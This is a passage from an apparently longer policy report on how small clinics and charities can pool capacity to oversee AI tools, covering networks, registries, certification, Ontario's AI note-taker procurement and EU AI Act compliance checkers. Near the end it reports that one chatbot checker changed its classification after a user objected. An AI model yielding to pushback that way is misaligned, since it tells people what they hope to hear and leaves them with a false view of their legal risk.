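*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a US network that the Health AI Partnership started in 2024 with philanthropic money. It connects four health centers for underserved communities and one community hospital with "hubs" that already have the expertise, such as larger hospitals and law firms. The hubs can help a member choose a tool, test it on local patients and monitor it. Members also meet monthly and can bring questions to office hours.

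The results of an independent evaluation were not available when the paper appeared, so there is no evidence yet that patients benefit. *Beyond the Hype*, the announcement of a talk about the project, reports that one member, a health center in Minneapolis, had to delay its planned predictive tool and worked on its governance instead. That work may have been useful, but it doesn't show whether a hub can find a fault in a tool.

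The paper's main precedent is a set of federally funded centers that helped small and rural practices adopt electronic records from 2010. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted them at least partly, compared with 58% of other practices. Practices that signed up for help were probably already more interested in electronic records, so the centers may not have caused the whole gap. Helping a clinic install software is also easier than helping it notice when the software is wrong.

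Gulamali and colleagues recommend that each member, even with a hub's help, have a core team covering project management, IT, analytics, clinical leadership and executive support. Outsiders can fill some of these roles. The two doctors could provide clinical leadership and executive support but would need outsiders for nearly everything else.

Larger networks can lend such people. OCHIN (2025), a nonprofit network for health centers, reports that more than 50 of its staff work on a federally funded program that supports centers across six record systems. Members also learn from each other. Signature Health, which has been trying AI note-takers since 2023, shares its results and lessons with other members, according to OCHIN's July 2026 account. This can teach a clinic how to introduce a note-taker, but the clinic would need pooled error counts to learn how often the note-taker is wrong.

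Radiology comes closest to the 25-clinic example. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology. Hospitals send the registry an AI tool's results, the radiologists' reports on the same scans, and details such as the scanner and software version, all without patients' names. A language model extracts the radiologist's finding from each report, and the registry calculates how often the tool and the radiologist agree. Each hospital can then compare itself with national figures and, according to the American College of Radiology's *Assess* page, with facilities of a similar type and region.

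If agreement between the tool and radiologists dropped after a scanner upgrade, the drop would appear on the hospital's dashboard, and staff could look up the cases behind it. But agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy. If a radiologist saw the tool's result first and followed a wrong one, the registry would count the case as a success. The registry is therefore more useful for detecting changes than for counting errors.

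The registry also requires a technical connection to the hospital's systems, and the hospital still decides whether to pause a tool. According to an undated Radiology Business report, *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined the college's related recognition program, but only four were fully live in the registry. The registry's list of supported uses (American College of Radiology, 2026) includes brain bleeds and spine fractures, but nothing like the clinic's triage tool.

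### Accreditation and free guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026. It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it is meant for hospitals and health systems and doesn't validate individual AI tools. A hospital could therefore be certified for its excellent procedures while using a poor triage tool.

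The commission made the standard flexible for small providers. It considered prescribing who should sit on a governance committee, then dropped the idea. William Walders, its chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that sometimes "the chief operating officer is the same person who's fixing the boiler". This flexibility is sensible, but it means the certificate is weaker evidence of who does the checking. The first health network to earn the certificate was Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large organization in New Jersey, so the certificate's value to a small clinic is still unknown.

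The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, patient groups and AI companies, published eight free governance playbooks a few days before the certification. An official from South Carolina's association of health centers, quoted in CHAI's announcement (CHAI, 2026), praised the playbooks for recognizing small centers' limited capacity.

The playbooks still require a lot of work. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for New York health centers, lists four starting steps for each of the eight playbooks, or 32 in all. A doctor could make an inventory of tools in an afternoon, but another step is to assess tools for bias on the center's own patients, and the example clinic has too few patients to do that alone. The slides also advise centers to explore shared services with their peers, which is the only realistic option for this step.

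CHAI also runs a public registry where vendors can submit model cards describing their tools. The registry could partly replace the cards that US health-record rules will stop requiring on 28 December. Submission is voluntary, so if a tool has no card, a clinic has good reason to ask the vendor why.

### Umbrella bodies and funders

An umbrella organization can employ someone its members couldn't afford individually. The Iowa Primary Care Association supports 14 health centers, and its director of technology, Kari Pape Rosentrater, helps them evaluate AI tools. In CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), she says teams at first didn't know what questions to ask. The association adapted CHAI's materials into playbooks that each center can change. One center is now piloting a tool that reschedules appointments, and the others can see how well it works before buying it.

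This account comes from the association itself, which reported saved time rather than errors found. The approach is still cheap and easy to copy. In a housing federation with 14 members, for example, one member could run the scoring tool alongside its normal ranking for three months and share the results with the other 13. The pilot should include a charity whose applicants are hard to place, because the others would learn little from a trial in the easiest setting.

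Funders could pay for such trials. Gulamali and colleagues report that two foundations are working with the Health AI Partnership on technical help for California clinics that serve low-income patients. A foundation whose grantees all want the same tool could pay for one proper test and refuse to fund licenses if the tool fails. That would give it more power over the vendor than any grantee has. But grantees may hesitate to report problems with a tool their funder chose, so reports should go to someone who doesn't decide on grants.

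Vetting bodies can also have ties to vendors. The national association of US health centers plans AI training with CHAI, according to Healthcare Dive. Healthcare Innovation's *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers* reports that the association also has an AI partnership with eClinicalWorks, whose record software supports 850 centers a year. The partnership may well help those centers, but a clinic deciding whether to leave eClinicalWorks should also consult someone outside the association.

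### Ontario's shared list of AI note-takers

Group purchasing gives small customers bargaining power and saves each of them from comparing vendors. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors of AI note-takers for health providers. Its *Tender-20123* describes the vendors as "pre-qualified" through a competitive process, and the arrangement runs from April 2025 to April 2028. A two-doctor clinic could reasonably treat a vendor's inclusion on the list as evidence that someone had checked its tool.

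The province's auditor general examined the process and concluded that the agency had not evaluated the tools adequately, in the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Evaluators had noted errors in the notes that the tools made from recorded consultations. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* gives the figures for the 20 systems:

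- 9 invented information, such as referrals that had not occurred.
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 17 missed important mental health details in at least one test.

The evaluators noticed these errors without a large sample or special techniques. But the errors hardly mattered in the scoring, because accuracy counted for 4% of the points and a presence in Ontario for 30%. A vendor could score zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still qualify. Vendors also ran the recordings through their systems unsupervised and sent in the results, so they could have improved the notes first.

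Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that eleven of the approved vendors had also not submitted the required outside reports or security certification, and that five had not submitted required risk or privacy assessments. Doctors who use such tools argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* that the most serious finding was the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified claims.

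Group purchasing could work much better than this. If the list had shown each system's test results, a clinic could have started with the eight that recorded the right drugs. The buyer could also run the recordings itself, repeat the test after updates, and remove vendors that fail.

Canada Health Infoway, a publicly funded body, ran a national program that gave primary care clinicians licenses for pre-qualified note-takers. It commissioned an independent evaluation covering 12,019 of the clinicians, which reported meaningful benefits for them. A buyer still needs to measure accuracy separately, because a tool can save a doctor an hour a day but sometimes record the wrong drug.

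### Outside auditors

An auditor can test a tool once for all its customers, but the certificate may not cover what a customer wants to know. ISO 27001, the security certification that Ontario asked for, concerns how a company protects information, so a vendor can meet it and still sell a note-taker that records referrals that were never made.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary of it. Several employers can share one audit of their pooled data, but any that already use the tool must contribute their own data. This is close to what small organizations need, because each may have too few applicants for a separate audit.

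Few employers seem to have published an audit report. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found reports from only 18. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation, but it does mean outsiders can't tell whether the law is working.

The housing charity couldn't afford its own audit, but it could ask the vendor for one and check who paid for it, which version the auditor tested, and whether the data included people like the charity's applicants. An audit that tested last year's version on applicants in another country would be weak evidence of how the tool works for the families applying this year.

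### The shared data protection officer

EU privacy law already lets some organizations share a data protection officer, who advises them and monitors their compliance. Public bodies, and organizations whose main work involves handling sensitive data on a large scale, must appoint one. Under Article 37 of the GDPR, a corporate group or several public bodies can share an officer, and any organization can hire an outside one under a service contract. The officer must be independent and report to top management, but the organization remains responsible for complying with the law.

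An AI oversight officer could work on the same terms. If 30 charities shared one who cost €60,000 a year, each would pay €2,000 and get about seven working days of her time. She could read the vendor's documents, design the monthly sample and look for patterns in the log. She couldn't review individual families' files, but the caseworkers are better at that.

The AI Act has no provision like Article 37, but it doesn't require the people who oversee a high-risk system to be the deployer's employees. A charity could therefore arguably assign part of the oversight to an outside officer. Her contract should let her suspend the tool, because otherwise she could only give advice.

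Experience with data protection officers is mixed. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, published the results of a joint inquiry by 25 authorities that drew more than 17,000 replies. Recurring problems included too little time, money and expertise, and weak independence. The replies covered both in-house and outside officers and were largely self-reported, so they don't establish which kind performs better. But sharing makes it easy to give an officer too many clients. With 100 clients instead of 30, she would have about two days a year for each.

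A shared officer can also have a conflict of interest. In 2022 Berlin's privacy regulator announced a €525,000 fine against a retail company whose officer also managed two service firms in the same corporate group. Those firms processed data for the company, so he was supervising his own decisions. Similarly, the charities' AI officer shouldn't earn commission from the scoring tool's vendor.

### Public help desks and compliance checkers

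The European Commission opened an AI Act service desk in October 2025. Anyone can use it for free to look up the law, fill in a questionnaire to see which rules apply, or send in a question. It is a good place for the charity to ask whether its tool is high-risk. But the desk can't see how the tool performs, and the Commission states on its Article 26 page that the summaries there are not legally binding.

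European Digital Innovation Hubs offer more practical help. The EU and national governments fund more than 200 of these regional centers, which provide training and let small companies and public bodies try out technology before investing. The clinic could ask one to help test its triage tool. The advocacy group may find it harder to qualify, for the same reason it may not count as a small enterprise. The hubs track their effect partly by scoring clients' "digital maturity" before and after helping them, but these scores don't show whether anyone became better at catching a tool's errors.

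Many organizations will instead turn to online compliance checkers. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 checkers and selected 12 that were public, popular and based on the final text of the 2024 Act. They wrote six scenarios, including a tool that screens CVs, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, and ran each through the eight checkers that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports. They also recorded which of 18 articles each of the 12 checkers covered.

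| Subject | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 10 |
| High-risk classification | 10 |
| Telling people about AI | 9 |
| AI literacy | 6 |
| Human oversight design | 5 |
| Deployers' duties | 5 |
| Record-keeping | 4 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 3 |

Coverage falls because classification depends on a few facts that the user knows, such as whether the tool sorts job applicants, while oversight and monitoring depend on evidence about what the logs contain, who reviews the outputs and what happens after an error. A questionnaire about whether oversight is effective collects only the user's opinion. None of the 12 checkers tested whether the user's answers were complete or consistent.

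The Commission's checker was among the strongest overall, but it didn't cover deployers' duties or the impact assessment. About 83% of the sentences in its reports contained words expressing uncertainty, such as "may". Some caution is right when the facts are unclear, but Tao and colleagues point out that a report could name the missing fact and explain how the answer depends on it.

Chatbot checkers covered more articles but were less consistent. Asked the same question, one classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its classification after the user objected, so a director who hopes her tool is low-risk could get that answer by arguing.

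The study's only high-risk scenario concerned a vendor, so the 48 reports don't show what a charity would learn about running a high-risk tool. The researchers chose the checkers in September 2025, and some may have improved since. For now, the director can use a checker to get a first idea of the tool's class, then send any doubtful point to the service desk.

Some official guidance has a similar weakness. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, a study of African companies that do business with the EU, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) observe that some compliance materials assume access to legal and technical specialists. They recommend that business associations develop shared materials, an approach that would suit a federation of charities just as well.

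### What a shared reviewer can miss

If the charities' shared officer fails to notice that a high-risk scoring tool discriminates, each charity is still legally responsible for its own use of the tool. Each charity therefore needs to know at least what the officer checked, when, and on which version of the tool.

A pooled result can also be wrong for one member. Suppose the 25 clinics find that the triage tool errs with 10% of patients who speak little English. Four-fifths of those patients speak Spanish, and the tool errs with 5% of them, the same as with everyone else. The rest speak Somali, and it errs with 30% of them, three times the pooled rate. A clinic whose patients mostly speak Somali could detect the problem on its own in about eight months, so it should keep its own count as well as contributing to the pool. Tools can also work differently at different sites because of how staff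 use them. Gulamali and colleagues cite research in which sepsis alerts reduced deaths in one setting and made no difference in another.

A shared mistake reaches every member at once, as a mistake in Ontario's list could have. Guidance can also spread mistakes. CHAI's risk tool includes human involvement among several risk factors and rates the risk from that factor "low" if an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts. But in several of the experiments described earlier, reviewers made the results worse. A hundred health centers that relied on this rating could all underestimate the same risk.

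If each of 25 clinics, working alone, has a 60% chance of finding a fault in a tool, an average of 10 will miss it. If they all rely on a shared specialist with a 90% chance of finding it, the average falls to 2.5, but there is a 10% chance that all 25 will miss it. The clinics can reduce that risk by continuing to check the tool themselves and telling each other what they find. If each has an independent 10% chance of noticing the fault in a given month, there is a 93% chance that at least one will, though the others benefit only if that clinic knows whom to contact.
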